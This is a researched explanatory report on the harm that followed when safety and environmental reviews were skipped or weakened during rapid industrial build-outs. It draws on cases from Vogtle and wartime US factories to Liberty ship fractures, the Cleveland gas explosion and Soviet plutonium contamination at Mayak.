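# Accidents and harm when safety and environmental review is bypassed in rapid build-outs

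## What do safety and environmental reviews do, and what does bypassing them mean?

Safety and environmental reviews are checks that a government requires before or during the construction of a factory, dam, power plant or other large facility. Some are done on paper years before construction starts, and others are done by inspectors on the site. Reviews take time, and governments in a hurry have often cut them back. They are most tempted to do this during a build-out, which is the rapid construction of many similar facilities or pieces of equipment, such as cargo ships in a war, dams in an industrialisation drive, or reactors and data centres today. Historians of industry have asked what harm followed. The answer also matters to forecasters who expect artificial intelligence and robots to expand industry within a few years, because an accident can halt a build-out as well as hurt people.

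Much of the vocabulary comes from American law. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they build, fund or permit. It is a procedural statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, so it governs how an agency decides but does not itself forbid harmful projects. There are three levels of review. An environmental impact statement is a detailed analysis of a major federal action with significant effects. An environmental assessment is a shorter document that shows either that the effects are insignificant or that a full statement is necessary. A categorical exclusion exempts from both a class of actions that an agency has declared normally harmless. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the act, estimated that about 95% of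 NEPA analyses were categorical exclusions and under 1% were full statements, according to *National Environmental Policy Act* (2014) by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

### One power plant from plan to operation

Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia, the first American reactors built from scratch in decades, show what each check is for.

The environmental study came first. In the *Final Environmental Impact Statement for an Early Site Permit* (2008), staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors, compared the effects of building and running new units at Vogtle with the effects at other sites, and considered ways to reduce the damage. They found no obviously superior site and recommended approval. A study of this kind can identify a poorly chosen site while moving the plant is still cheap, but it cannot detect bad workmanship because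 construction has not started.

The next step is the licence, which covers the design. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the applicant files a safety analysis that describes the reactor, the site, a range of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or reduce their effects. NRC staff check the analysis against the regulations, an independent advisory committee also reviews it, and a public hearing follows. Vogtle's type of licence also lists inspections and tests with acceptance criteria that the finished plant must meet before the operator may load fuel.

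NRC inspectors check the plant during construction. In June 2021 they began a special inspection of Unit 3 at Plant Vogtle after the operator, Southern Nuclear, had reported about 600 violations of the rules on separating electrical cables, according to WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues*. The rules exist so that a single event cannot disable both a safety system and its backup. NRC (2021) announced that the operator had failed to keep cables properly apart for the reactor coolant pumps and for equipment that shuts the reactor down, and had sometimes not reported the faults in its own correction programme. The inspectors rated the cable fault as having low to moderate significance. Workers spent thousands of hours on corrections and the schedule slipped by several months, officials told S&P Global (2021), but the public faced no added risk because the reactor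 held no fuel.

The other inspectors are responsible for worker safety and usually come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. At Plant Bowen, another Georgia Power site, OSHA (2016) opened an investigation after an electric arc severely burned a worker, and found that the employers had not powered down a cabinet before the job began. It proposed $122,000 in fines. Because the inspection came after the injury, it could only help protect workers on later jobs.

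Then the operator runs the plant and monitors it. The NRC found that Vogtle Unit 3 had met its acceptance criteria on 3 August 2022, and the operator finished loading fuel on 17 October, according to POWER's *Vogtle Unit 3 In-Service Date Slides to May or June*. During start-up testing, a pipe in the cooling system vibrated because construction workers had not installed enough bracing (Amy 2024, *Vibrations in cooling system mean new Georgia nuclear reactor will again be delayed*). None of the earlier checks had caught this fault. A similar fault in Unit 4 delayed its start beyond a 30 March 2024 deadline, and Georgia Power expected to lose $30 million in profit for each month of delay.

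Liability applies only after something has gone wrong. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, owners insure each reactor site for $500 million, and all licensees share any costs above that sum through a pool of about $15 billion, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The prospect of paying gives owners a reason to take care. But the act also caps what they can owe. Congress intended the cap to encourage investors, but it must weaken owners' incentive to prevent the very largest accidents.

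### Ways of bypassing a check

Governments bypass review when they exempt a project from it, shorten it, let the project's promoter conduct it or don't enforce it. They can also keep the rules secret, usually alongside one of the other methods, which makes that method harder to notice. The United States has recently done each of these.

Exemption is the clearest form of bypass. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026) exempted the siting, construction and operation of advanced reactors from detailed NEPA study. It took effect on 2 February 2026, a month before the deadline for public comments on it. The exemption applies only if the department first determines that a project's design, fuel and radioactive inventory sufficiently reduce the risk of harm beyond the site, and that the project can manage its waste lawfully.

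When a deadline is compressed, the agency still does a study, but a smaller one. In April 2025 the Department of the Interior (2025) announced that, for energy and mining projects, it would complete impact statements in roughly 28 days instead of about two years, and assessments in about 14 days instead of up to one year. Two years is the limit that the U.S. Code now sets for impact statements, and it is already shorter than the past average of 4.5 years, according to federal figures cited by the R Street Institute (2021), a think tank.

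The US has a long history of letting the same agency promote nuclear power and review its safety. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both encourage the industry and protect the public from it, functions that an NRC history calls "inseparable and incompatible". Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave regulation to the new NRC. A 2025 pilot programme partly reversed that separation by letting the Department of Energy, which is promoting new reactor designs, also approve experimental commercial ones. A department lawyer told company executives, "Our job is to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier" (Brumfiel, 2026, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*).

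A rule can be bypassed without being repealed if no one enforces it. EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports that the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, counts 618 federal workplace inspectors, enough to visit each workplace once every 191 years. The federation has an interest in the matter, and an average over all workplaces understates how often inspectors visit dangerous ones. But with so few inspectors, compliance can depend a good deal on the employer's goodwill.

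Brumfiel, a reporter for the public broadcaster NPR, found that the Energy Department had rewritten more than a dozen internal orders on safety and security for that same reactor programme, cut over 750 pages from them, and shared the new orders with the companies without telling the public they existed. The department published them about a month after his report. Page counts are a poor measure of safety, and one of the critics he quoted, the former department official Kathryn Huff, agreed that at least one of the deleted principles deserved another look. But she objected that outsiders had no chance to argue about it.

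None of these methods removes every check. Interior's fast procedures, for instance, leave the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and state law in force, according to a separate Department of the Interior (2025) document. Saying that a project "skipped review" therefore tells readers little unless they know which check it skipped and what that check was meant to find.

### Three causes and three kinds of harm

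Rushed projects that end badly tend to have several problems. One is speed itself, which can mean long shifts, crews crowded into the same space, or a manager cutting a test short. Another is inexperience, whether among newly hired workers or engineers working with an untried design. The last is a lack of oversight by anyone independent of the builder.

The Energy Department's pilot programme combined a tight schedule, untested designs and rules cut to about a third of their former length. The president's order of May 2025 set a goal of three working reactors by 4 July 2026, although research reactors typically take at least two years from the start of construction, according to Huff. If one of the reactors failed, an investigator would struggle to tell which of the three factors had caused the failure.

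Vogtle helps a little to separate the effects of speed from those of missing oversight. The owners had planned to finish both units by 2017, but Unit 3 began commercial operation only in July 2023. Workers made some 600 cable errors even though NRC inspectors watched throughout. Inexperience looks like a better explanation than haste or missing oversight, since the country had built almost no reactors for a generation, though a project that is years late is also under schedule pressure. A country can build fast and hire more inspectors if missing oversight causes most of the harm, but if speed is the main cause, inspectors help only so far as they catch mistakes or slow the work.

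Harms differ by when they appear. An immediate accident happens during the work, and its date and victim are known. In 2023 a 34-year-old steelworker died after falling 60 feet at the site of a Hyundai electric-car plant in Georgia. In *US Department of Labor places Louisiana contractor in severe violator enforcement program* (2023), OSHA blamed the contractor's failure to follow required fall protection. A latent defect is a fault that workers build in but that appears only in later use, like the unbraced pipe. Slow contamination builds up gradually in groundwater or in lungs, and people may fall ill long after the builders have gone. Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026) reports AFL-CIO figures that 5,070 American workers died of traumatic injuries in 2024 and that job-related illness kills an estimated 135,000 a year. The illness figure is a much rougher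 estimate than the injury count, but even a large error would leave illness as the far larger cause of death.

A good record on one kind of harm is little evidence about the others. The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Owner, contractor applaud 53 million man-hours without lost-time injury* reports that the owner and contractor at Vogtle celebrated 53 million working hours without an injury that made anyone miss a shift. Workers at the same site ran the safety cables too close together.

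### Rates and counts

A build-out adds workers, and more workers have more accidents even if each is as safe as before. If a shipyard with 10,000 workers has 10 deaths a year, its annual death rate is 100 per 100,000 workers. If the workforce doubles to 20,000 and deaths rise by 60%, to 16 a year, the rate falls to 80 per 100,000. Each worker's risk of death is then 20% lower, even though six more people die each year.

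The denominator matters too. If each worker in the enlarged yard also works 20% more hours, deaths per hour worked have fallen by a third, since 1.6 ÷ (2 × 1.2) is about 0.67. The mix of workers can change the rate as well. American workers aged 65 and over die on the job at nearly three times the rate of others, according to the AFL-CIO, so a yard's death rate may rise when it brings back retirees, even if no job has become more dangerous. Injuries are harder to compare than deaths because so many go unreported, and a wartime yard that starts keeping proper records will seem to become more dangerous. The AFL-CIO estimates that the true number of injuries and illnesses in American private industry is 5.0 to 7.5 million a year, according to Georgetown University's *Kalmanovitz practitioner fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report*.

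### Why famous disasters mislead

Most of what people know about skipped reviews comes from disasters, which are a biased sample. Suppose that of 1,000 projects, 800 skipped review and 200 went through it, and that 5% of each group failed. There would be 40 disasters without review and 10 with it. A historian who studied only the disasters would find that 80% of them lacked review and might well conclude that skipping it caused them, even though review made no difference in this example. To see this, the historian would also need to count the 760 projects that skipped review and did not fail.

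Hindsight makes this worse, because an inquiry after an accident looks for neglected checks and will find some at most large sites. If a fire had disabled Vogtle's shutdown equipment, accounts of it would have focused on the cable faults that the operator had not reported. Some of the bias is in the opposite direction, because disaster histories leave out many of the successes of review and much of the harm from its absence. A fault that an inspector catches before the fuel arrives results in a press release, and slow contamination seldom produces a single day that people remember.

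A convincing test would compare reviewed and unreviewed projects from the same period, with similar technology, crews and pace. It would measure rates of harm and follow the projects long enough for latent defects to show. It would also need a plausible link between the missing check and the harm, since no environmental impact statement would have found the unbraced pipe. The hardest condition to meet is that the two groups be equally risky to begin with, because agencies grant exclusions to work they consider harmless. A simple comparison would therefore show excluded projects doing less damage than fully studied ones, which would make review look dangerous. Governments have not collected much of the data needed for a better comparison. The GAO found that agencies do not routinely track how many exclusions and assessments they complete, and that information on the benefits of NEPA studies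 is "largely qualitative".

A government that cuts a two-year study to 28 days immediately saves up to 23 months, if builders were waiting for the study. Any accident that follows may not happen until years later, and could then cause delays through repairs, a halt to construction or stricter rules for every similar plant. This makes it hard to forecast whether the shortcut saves time overall.

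## How much harm did American war production do between 1941 and 1945?

Between 1941 and 1945 the United States hastily built shipyards, aircraft factories and munitions plants, staffed them with millions of people new to industry, and ran many of them around the clock. Congress did not create OSHA until 1970, so state inspectors enforced whatever safety codes their states had, and the agencies that bought ships and shells could add safety conditions to their contracts. But the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected injury reports from more than 50,000 establishments a year, which can be used to calculate injury rates as well as counts.

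### Injuries and deaths by year

In 1943, the worst year, 2,414,000 people suffered disabling injuries, and 18,400 of them died (Kossoris 1944, *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics called an injury disabling if it killed the worker, left a permanent impairment, or kept the worker off the job for at least a full day after the accident. About 95% of the injured had no lasting impairment. Among these workers, those in manufacturing missed an average of 16 days.

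The totals for most other years in the table come from *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (Kossoris, 1945), and the 1945 total comes from the National Park Service's *Hazards on the Home Front*. The 1948 totals and the two rate columns come from *Work Injuries in the United States During 1948* (Barker, 1950). The rates are per hour worked, with the 1940 level set at 100.

| Year | Disabling injuries, all industries | Deaths, all industries | Injury rate in manufacturing | Rate of death and permanent total disability in manufacturing |
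|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 1,375,600 | – | 95 | 100 |
| 1940 | – | – | 100 | 100 |
| 1941 | 2,180,200 | – | 114 | 112 |
| 1942 | 2,267,700 | 18,100 | 124 | 99 |
| 1943 | 2,414,000 | 18,400 | 125 | 99 |
| 1944 | 2,230,400 | 15,900 | 117 | 88 |
| 1945 | over 2,000,000 | – | 109 | 88 |
| 1948 | 1,960,000 | 16,500 | 93 | 72 |

Injuries rose by 75% between 1938 and 1943. Employment also rose, from about 44 million civilians to about 54 million by Census Bureau estimates, so the injury rate rose less, from about 31 to 44 per 1,000 workers. Nearly all of that increase in the rate came before Pearl Harbor. The rate was already 43 in 1941, when factories were filling orders for Britain and American rearmament, and it had dropped to 41 by 1944.

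How much the injury rate rose during the war depends on which pre-war year is used for comparison. There was a recession in 1938, and injury rates tend to fall in recessions, when factories slow down and lay off their newest workers. In 1937, a busier year, the manufacturing rate was as high as in 1941. The 1943 rate was 25% higher than in 1940 but only 10% higher than in 1937, and slightly lower than in 1929. So the war undid about a decade of progress in factory safety, and manufacturers had recovered all of it by 1948.

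More surprisingly, the rate of the worst injuries rose only briefly. Deaths and permanent total disabilities per hour worked in manufacturing jumped by 12% in 1941, fell back to the pre-war level in 1942 and were 12% below it by 1944. One possible reason is that new workers mostly had minor accidents. Another is that plants with new first-aid stations recorded small injuries better.

The index misses the first year of a new plant, when the crew is least experienced, because the BLS calculated each year's change only from establishments that had reported in both that year and the one before. Without that restriction, the manufacturing rate rose from 15.3 disabling injuries per million hours in 1940 to 20.0 in 1943, an increase of 31% instead of 25%. New plants and the movement of workers into more dangerous industries may each account for some of the difference.

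The number of injuries in manufacturing rose by 26% from 1942 to 1943, but hours worked rose by almost exactly as much, so the injury rate barely changed, from 19.9 to 20.0.

Kossoris traced more than half of the fall in deaths in 1944 to construction, where deaths fell from 2,500 to 1,100 because the country had almost stopped building factories and highways. Construction work had not become safer. The injury rate among the construction firms he surveyed rose slightly, from 26.1 to 27.7 per million hours.

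### Who died, and in which industries

The 18,400 workplace deaths in 1943 come to about 34 per 100,000 workers, roughly ten times the present American rate. But war plants accounted for only a minority of these deaths. Agriculture had the most, 4,800, though the BLS had only fragmentary data on farms. Manufacturing had 3,100, construction 2,500, and mining and quarrying 2,000.

The BLS survey covered 10.8 million manufacturing employees, about 64% of the total. That implies a total of some 17 million and a death rate of about 18 per 100,000, roughly half the rate for all workers. *Coal-Mine Accidents In The United States 1942* records 1,471 deaths in 910 million hours of work, an hourly death rate about twenty times that of manufacturing in 1943. Miners produced a record 640 million tons of coal in 1942, much of it for the war economy, so a count limited to munitions plants would miss some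 of the deaths that war production caused.

In 1943, most of the industries that made weapons had injury rates below the manufacturing average of 20.0 per million hours. The rate was 9.7 in aircraft plants, 12.2 in tank plants and 15.5 in gun plants, compared with 35.3 in breweries. The war industries had new buildings, and their customer, the government, wanted few interruptions. They also drew workers away from more dangerous jobs such as logging, where the rate was 82.2, so some of those workers were probably safer in war work.

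Shipbuilding was the exception, with an injury rate of 33.1 in 1942 and 31.5 in 1943. In 1944 its rate fell by a quarter, to 23.6, while the rate for all manufacturing fell by 8%. Shipbuilding had about 102,000 disabling injuries in 1943, an eighth of the manufacturing total. About 700 employees of private shipyards died of work injuries in 1943 and 1944 together, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal Work Injuries in Shipyards, 1943 and 1944* (1945).

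Kossoris credited the improvement largely to the US Maritime Commission, which ordered most of the merchant ships and, with the Navy, ran a safety and health programme in the yards that held its contracts. But the shipyard workforce was also more experienced by 1944, and no yards were deliberately left out of the programme for comparison, so it is unclear from the figures how much each factor contributed. The figures do show that yards could become much safer while still building ships very quickly.

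Some reported improvements came from changes in which plants were surveyed. The rate in slaughtering and meat packing apparently fell from 47.6 to 35.9 in 1944, but a larger and safer group of plants had joined the survey, and Kossoris found practically no change in the 202 plants that had reported in both years. He attributed most of the rise in breweries, from 35.3 to 46.2, to worn equipment and poor packaging materials. Breweries had low priority for new machinery, so the build-out contributed to injuries in an industry outside it.

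Accidents took little time away from production. Injured workers lost 56.8 million days in 1943, less than 0.5% of the days that 54 million people would work in a year. Kossoris also counted the future work lost through deaths and permanent impairments, which raises the total to 274 million days, or a year's work by 914,000 people, still under 2% of the workforce. A government that cared only about output would have had a reason to prevent accidents, but not enough reason to slow the build-out much.

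### Did 300,000 people die on the home front?

The BLS estimates for 1942, 1943 and 1944 add up to 52,400 deaths from accidents at work. Even if 1941 and 1945 had each been as bad as 1943, the five-year total would be about 89,000. Some popular accounts put deaths on the American home front at 300,000, which is too high to fit these estimates if it means deaths from accidents at work.

The number may originally have counted something else. The Twentieth Century's *1942* (2013), a blog post, puts American deaths from all accidents, including car crashes and falls at home, at 101,513 in 1941 and 93,000 in 1942. Three such years would come to nearly 300,000. The number may instead have counted permanent disabilities. The War Production Board's *Industrial Health and Safety*, a wartime pamphlet for trade unions, gives BLS figures of 36,500 workers killed and 212,300 permanently disabled in 1942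 and 1943. Adding the 1944 estimates brings the number of permanently disabled to about 308,000. Both explanations are plausible, but they are guesses.

The claim that industrial deaths exceeded combat deaths each year until some time in 1943 is more modest and holds up better. mathscinotes' *Quote of the Day* (2013), another blog post, attributes it from memory to two historians on television. It is plausible for 1942, when 18,100 Americans died at work and few American ground troops had yet fought. However, the comparison is a poor measure of risk, because the workforce was many times larger than the forces in combat.

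On average, military service was far deadlier than factory work, although the National Park Service cites the historian Andrew Kersten for the view that defence jobs could be more dangerous than serving at the front. About 292,000 of the 16 million Americans who served in the war died in battle, or 1.8%, whereas a factory worker's chance of dying on the job in 1943 was about 0.02%.

The official figures cover only civilians, so they leave out most of the 320 people who died when an ammunition ship exploded in July 1944 at Port Chicago, a naval pier near San Francisco. Most of the dead were sailors loading munitions, and the Navy had given them no formal training in handling explosives.

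The figures also leave out most disease. The War Production Board reported that occupational disease made up only 1% to 3% of paid compensation claims, but warned that this understated the problem. For example, shipyard workers insulated pipes and boilers with asbestos, which can cause cancer thirty or more years after exposure, so wartime figures could not have included those deaths. The tables also omit contamination from the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State.

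### Why accidents increased

The National Park Service's history describes several changes that happened in the plants at the same time. Experienced foremen left for the armed forces, and their replacements often knew little about the work. Managers squeezed new machines into old buildings and ran two or three shifts a day, which left little time for maintenance. Some companies became lax about safety codes, and many new workers learned their jobs without learning to do them safely. The last two problems were failures of oversight, while the rest came from speed and inexperience.

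At the Kaiser shipyards in Richmond, California, first-aid stations and hospitals recorded 13,261 fractures. One woman fractured her skull when she fell 60 feet from the top deck of a hull. Safety campaigns used cartoon characters such as "Otto Nobetter" and put much of the blame on workers, but the War Production Board held management mainly responsible. It thought most accidents involved both faulty equipment and unsafe habits, and it urged unions to press for joint safety committees and to send their own representatives on inspections.

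In *Health on the Home Front*, Fishback and Jaworski (2014) collected new data on infant health and industrial accidents to test the common view, based mostly on national economic totals, that mobilisation improved American living standards. They found that the incidence of industrial accidents rose by 16%. The opening or expansion of a war plant was also associated with 7 additional infant deaths per 1,000 live births in 1942, roughly a sixth of the national rate of about 40 per 1,000. Health returned to its pre-war level soon after 1945.

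The accident finding agrees in direction with the BLS series. The infant deaths are more disturbing, because no count of work injuries would include them. A new plant could bring thousands of people to a town that lacked the houses, sewers or doctors to serve them, and any of those shortages could harm infants. A modern environmental impact statement would normally consider such pressures, but NEPA did not become law until 1970.

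This association does not prove that the plants caused the deaths, because families who moved for war work may have been poorer or less healthy than those already there. The association also combines the effects of everything that came with a plant, so it cannot show how many infant deaths a proper study of housing and sanitation would have prevented.

### Explosions in ordnance plants

Ordnance plants made explosives and loaded them into shells, bombs and mines. There were reportedly 667 explosions and fires in ordnance production during the war. One of the worst was early on 5 June 1942 at the Elwood Ordnance Plant in Illinois, where a building blew up while workers inside were handling anti-tank mines, killing about 48 people.

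A raw count that mixes small fires with fatal explosions is a poor guide to risk. Explosives makers had 5.3 disabling injuries per million hours worked in 1943, about a quarter of the manufacturing average, and the same in 1944. Kossoris took this as proof that employers could make even extremely hazardous industries safe.

His own figures also show that injuries in explosives plants were more severe. In 1943, 4.6% of them caused death or permanent total disability, compared with 0.4% in manufacturing as a whole. Multiplying each share by its injury rate gives about 0.24 such injuries per million hours in explosives and 0.08 in manufacturing. A worker in an explosives plant was therefore much less likely to get hurt than a manufacturing worker in general, but about three times as likely to die or never work again. In 1944 that ratio fell to about one and a half.

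One would expect that pattern from the rules these plants followed. Under the Army's quantity-distance tables, the more explosive a building held, the farther it had to stand from its neighbours. Earth banks deflected blasts upwards, and managers limited how many people and how much explosive could be in a room at once. Guards searched workers for matches, and workers used tools and shoes that would not make sparks. Some of these measures prevented ignition, while others were meant to stop an explosion from spreading, on the assumption that a building would blow up sooner or later. At Elwood, the explosion destroyed the building and killed the people in it, but it did not spread to the rest of the plant.

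Many of these rules came from an earlier disaster. In 1926 lightning set off explosions at the Navy's ammunition depot at Lake Denmark, New Jersey, and Congress responded by creating a permanent board on the safe storage of ammunition. When the build-out began, the services already had tested rules and officers who knew them. The rules also caused little delay, since they mostly required more land, and the government put the new plants on large rural sites.

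The War Department also had a general safety programme. According to the War Production Board, it recommended a central safety committee in any establishment with more than 500 employees, and additional committees for each department and shift in those with more than 1,000. These measures were modest, but the ordnance plants are still the clearest wartime case of a very fast build-out that kept its most important checks.

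### Welded ships that broke

The most famous latent defect of the war was in ships. American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels, and more than 500 T2 tankers. Older ships had riveted hulls, but riveting was slow and needed skilled crews, so the wartime yards used welding instead. They welded large sections in sheds or on open ground, lifted them into place with cranes and welded them together. The average time to build a Liberty ship fell from about eight months to about six weeks.

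On 16 January 1943, the new tanker *Schenectady* was docked in calm water in Portland, Oregon, when its deck and sides cracked almost all the way round and the hull jackknifed. People heard the noise at least a mile away. Later that year the Liberty ship *John P. Gaines* broke in two off Alaska, and ten people died.

The fractures required several conditions at once, the first of which was steel that became brittle in the cold. Ship plate normally stretches before it tears, which absorbs energy and gives a crack time to stop. Below a certain temperature, it can split with hardly any stretching. That temperature depends on the steel's chemistry and grain, and for much of the wartime plate it was within the range that ships encountered in a northern winter.

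Cold weather made the plate brittle, and cracks started where stress was concentrated. A ship bends as waves pass under it or when its cargo is unevenly loaded, which puts the deck under tension. The deck of a Liberty ship had large cargo hatches with square corners. The tension had to go around these openings, so it was concentrated at the corners, where it could be several times the average. A flaw in a weld also concentrated stress, but on a smaller scale. The *Schenectady* had no large cargo hatches, and its crack began at a defective weld in a part of the deck where stress was already high.

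Welding then allowed the crack to spread. In a riveted ship, a crack often stops at the edge of a plate because each plate is a separate piece of metal. A welded hull is in effect one continuous piece, so a crack that started in cold, brittle steel could cross the welds and go right around the ship in seconds.

Counts of fractures in welded merchant ships vary widely, partly because some writers include only Liberty ships and others count every small crack. The most reliable figures come from the final report of the official Board of Investigation, published after the war. Of the 4,694 ships it considered, 970, or about one in five, had fractured. In 24 ships a crack ran all the way across the main strength deck. Eight ships were lost, and 26 people died. Although the ship failures are much better remembered, they killed far fewer people than the 700 or so who died among shipyard workers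 in 1943 and 1944.

The board blamed the fractures on a combination of notches in the structure, some from the design and some from poor workmanship, and steel that was sensitive to notches at service temperatures. It gave little weight to the theory that residual stresses from welding were the cause. Haste and inexperience clearly contributed to the bad welds, but the square hatch corners were part of the design, so slower work would not have eliminated them.

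It is harder to say whether better oversight would have caught the problem. In March 1943 a Senate committee under Harry Truman heard that employees at a Carnegie-Illinois steel mill had falsified test results for ship plate. But the standard tests measured how hard a plate could be pulled before it broke, not whether it would split at a notch in the cold, so even an honest inspector could have passed brittle steel. Engineers had some warning from a new welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium, which had cracked and collapsed in 1938. A thorough independent review might have taken that seriously, but the shipbuilding rules of the time did not require anyone to.

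The government never ordered a fleet-wide stop. Yards changed the design of ships still under construction and altered finished ships between voyages. They rounded or reinforced the hatch corners and removed other notches, such as a cut-out for the boarding ladder in the top edge of the hull. They also fitted crack arrestors by cutting a long slot in the deck or side plating and riveting a steel strap over it. The strap carried the load across the gap, but a crack that reached the slot had no continuous metal to run through.

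The board found that the arrestors limited the spread of cracks and that the altered hatch corners reduced their number, though neither measure replaced the steel. The repairs worked because engineers could make a brittle hull tolerable without fully understanding it, and because small cracks gave warning before most ships failed. In 1943 the Allies were still losing ships to submarines, and keeping thousands of vessels in port would have led to more deaths than the fractures did.

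### The Cleveland gas explosion

The East Ohio Gas Company had a similar problem with cold steel, but without the warnings. In 1941 it opened a plant in Cleveland that turned natural gas into liquid, stored it, and warmed it back into gas on cold days when demand was high. Natural gas takes up about one six-hundredth as much space as a liquid, but it has to stay at about −162°C. The company began with three spherical tanks and added a larger, cylindrical one as war industry used more gas.

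On the afternoon of 20 October 1944 the fourth tank failed and emptied. There was no dike big enough to hold the liquid, so it ran into the streets and storm sewers, where it evaporated, mixed with air and exploded. The fire weakened the legs of one of the spheres, which collapsed about twenty minutes later and released more gas. About 130 people died. The plant stood next to a neighbourhood of closely built houses, and many of the dead lived there.

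The inner wall of the tank was steel with about 3.5% nickel. Nickel keeps steel tough in the cold, and later builders of such tanks generally used 9% nickel steel or aluminium. Many accounts attribute the choice of 3.5% steel to a wartime nickel shortage. The older spheres were reportedly of similar steel and had held gas safely for more than three years, so the new tank's shape or faults in its welding may have mattered as much as the steel. The federal Bureau of Mines investigated but could not establish exactly what had started the failure.

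The case against the site is stronger because it holds whatever triggered the accident. The Bureau of Mines recommended that companies keep such plants away from homes and surround the tanks with dikes. Both precautions were possible with the knowledge of 1941, and oil companies already put dikes around their tanks. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about brittle fracture could have asked where the liquid would go if a tank leaked. No national standard required anyone to ask, because the first one for liquefied gas plants did not appear until 1967.

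Writers on the gas industry often say that the explosion held back liquefied gas in the United States for decades, and the dates partly support this. East Ohio did not rebuild the plant, and American utilities did not return to large-scale storage of liquefied gas until the mid-1960s, about twenty years later. Fear of another explosion like the one in Cleveland was surely part of the reason.

But liquefied gas also became less necessary after the war, because new pipelines carried cheap gas from Texas to the northern cities and utilities could store it underground in old gas fields. There was also hardly an industry to delay, since Cleveland had the country's only full-scale commercial plant. Twenty years is therefore best read as an upper limit on the delay the accident caused.

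## What failed in the race for the atomic bomb and in China's dam-building drive?

The Cleveland explosion happened in the middle of a city, and the Bureau of Mines published its investigation. The harm from the Soviet and American plutonium plants was easier to hide because much of it took years to appear. The Chinese government kept quiet even about a flood that killed tens of thousands of people in a few hours.

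### Mayak and the Techa river

The Soviet Union began its bomb programme in earnest in August 1945, after the American attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's longtime security chief, directed the construction of Mayak, a plutonium works in the southern Urals. Workers built it in great haste and secrecy. Its first reactor started up in June 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, sooner than most American officials had expected.

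Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel in a reactor. To extract it, workers dissolve the used fuel in acid, which leaves a large volume of highly radioactive liquid. Mayak did not need an independent regulator's approval for what it did with this liquid. The officials who had to deliver the plutonium also decided how much contamination was acceptable.

From 1949 Mayak discharged much of its waste into the Techa, a small river with villages along its banks. The discharges totalled 76 million cubic metres and contained about 10<sup>17</sup> becquerels of radioactivity, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. (A becquerel is one atomic decay per second.) About 95% of the radioactivity entered the river in the 21 months from March 1950 to November 1951.

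Villagers drank the water and cooked with it. A fifth of the radioactivity came from isotopes of strontium, which the body stores in bone because strontium is chemically similar to calcium. The stored strontium irradiates the marrow, where blood cells form. Radioactive caesium in the river also irradiated people from outside the body. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023) report in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies* that more than 30,000 riverside residents were exposed between 1950 and 1961.

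The best evidence of later illness concerns leukaemia. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that most of the excess cases appeared 5 to 20 years after the contamination began, and that people with higher doses had more of them. One analysis attributed about 20 of 50 recorded leukaemia deaths to radiation. It estimated 0.85 extra cases a year for every 10,000 people exposed to one gray each, a measure of the energy that radiation deposits in the body (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.5). Radiation therefore very probably caused some of the leukaemia, but the number of cases is uncertain.

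The same review describes higher death rates from all cancers among exposed people between 1950 and 1982 than among unexposed people in the region. Doctors also diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in villagers on the upper river, where low blood-cell counts and stillbirths were up to five times as common as usual. These findings are harder to interpret than the leukaemia results because researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades later, and poverty or poor medical care could explain some of the difference between villages.

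The authorities responded slowly. During the 1950s they restricted use of the river and moved thousands of villagers away. From 1951 Mayak greatly reduced its discharges into the river by sending much of its waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake nearby. Part of the lake dried out in 1967, and the wind spread contaminated sediment over 1,800 square kilometres. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* puts that release at about 0.2 petabecquerels (PBq, or 10<sup>15</sup> becquerels), 0.2% of what had gone into the Techa.

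### The Kyshtym explosion

Mayak kept its most radioactive liquid waste in underground steel tanks. Radioactive decay kept heating the waste for years, so the operators had to cool the tanks with water. After one tank's cooling system failed, the liquid gradually evaporated and left behind dry nitrate and acetate salts from the extraction process. Acetates can burn and nitrates supply oxygen, so the mixture became explosive as it heated up.

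The tank exploded on 29 September 1957. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it threw the tank's contents into the air. The tank had to dry out and overheat before it could explode, so operators with reliable instruments and a spare cooling circuit would have had time to prevent it.

The tooth study puts the release at 740 PBq, ten times the 74 PBq estimated by Shishkina and colleagues. The usual explanation is that the larger figure covers everything that left the tank, about nine-tenths of which fell close by. Wind carried the rest north-east, where it contaminated a strip of land about 300 kilometres long, known as the East Urals Radioactive Trace.

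The authorities evacuated the worst-affected villages within 10 days, but residents had already received external doses of 650 to 1,300 milligrays, according to the tooth study. A person receives roughly one milligray a year from natural sources outside the body. Villagers 35 to 55 kilometres from the plant received 50 to 270 milligrays, and some waited up to 250 days to leave. In all, the authorities moved 10,000 to 12,000 people.

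The often repeated claim that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness has little support in the medical literature. Researchers still study the people exposed in 1957 as a separate group, but the evidence of later illness is weaker than for the Techa villagers, who swallowed strontium for years.

Mayak's own workers could also receive substantial radiation doses in the early years, when the technology was still under development, according to *Radiation Effects on Mortality from Solid Cancers*. Russian researchers began actively following their health only in the 1980s and 1990s.

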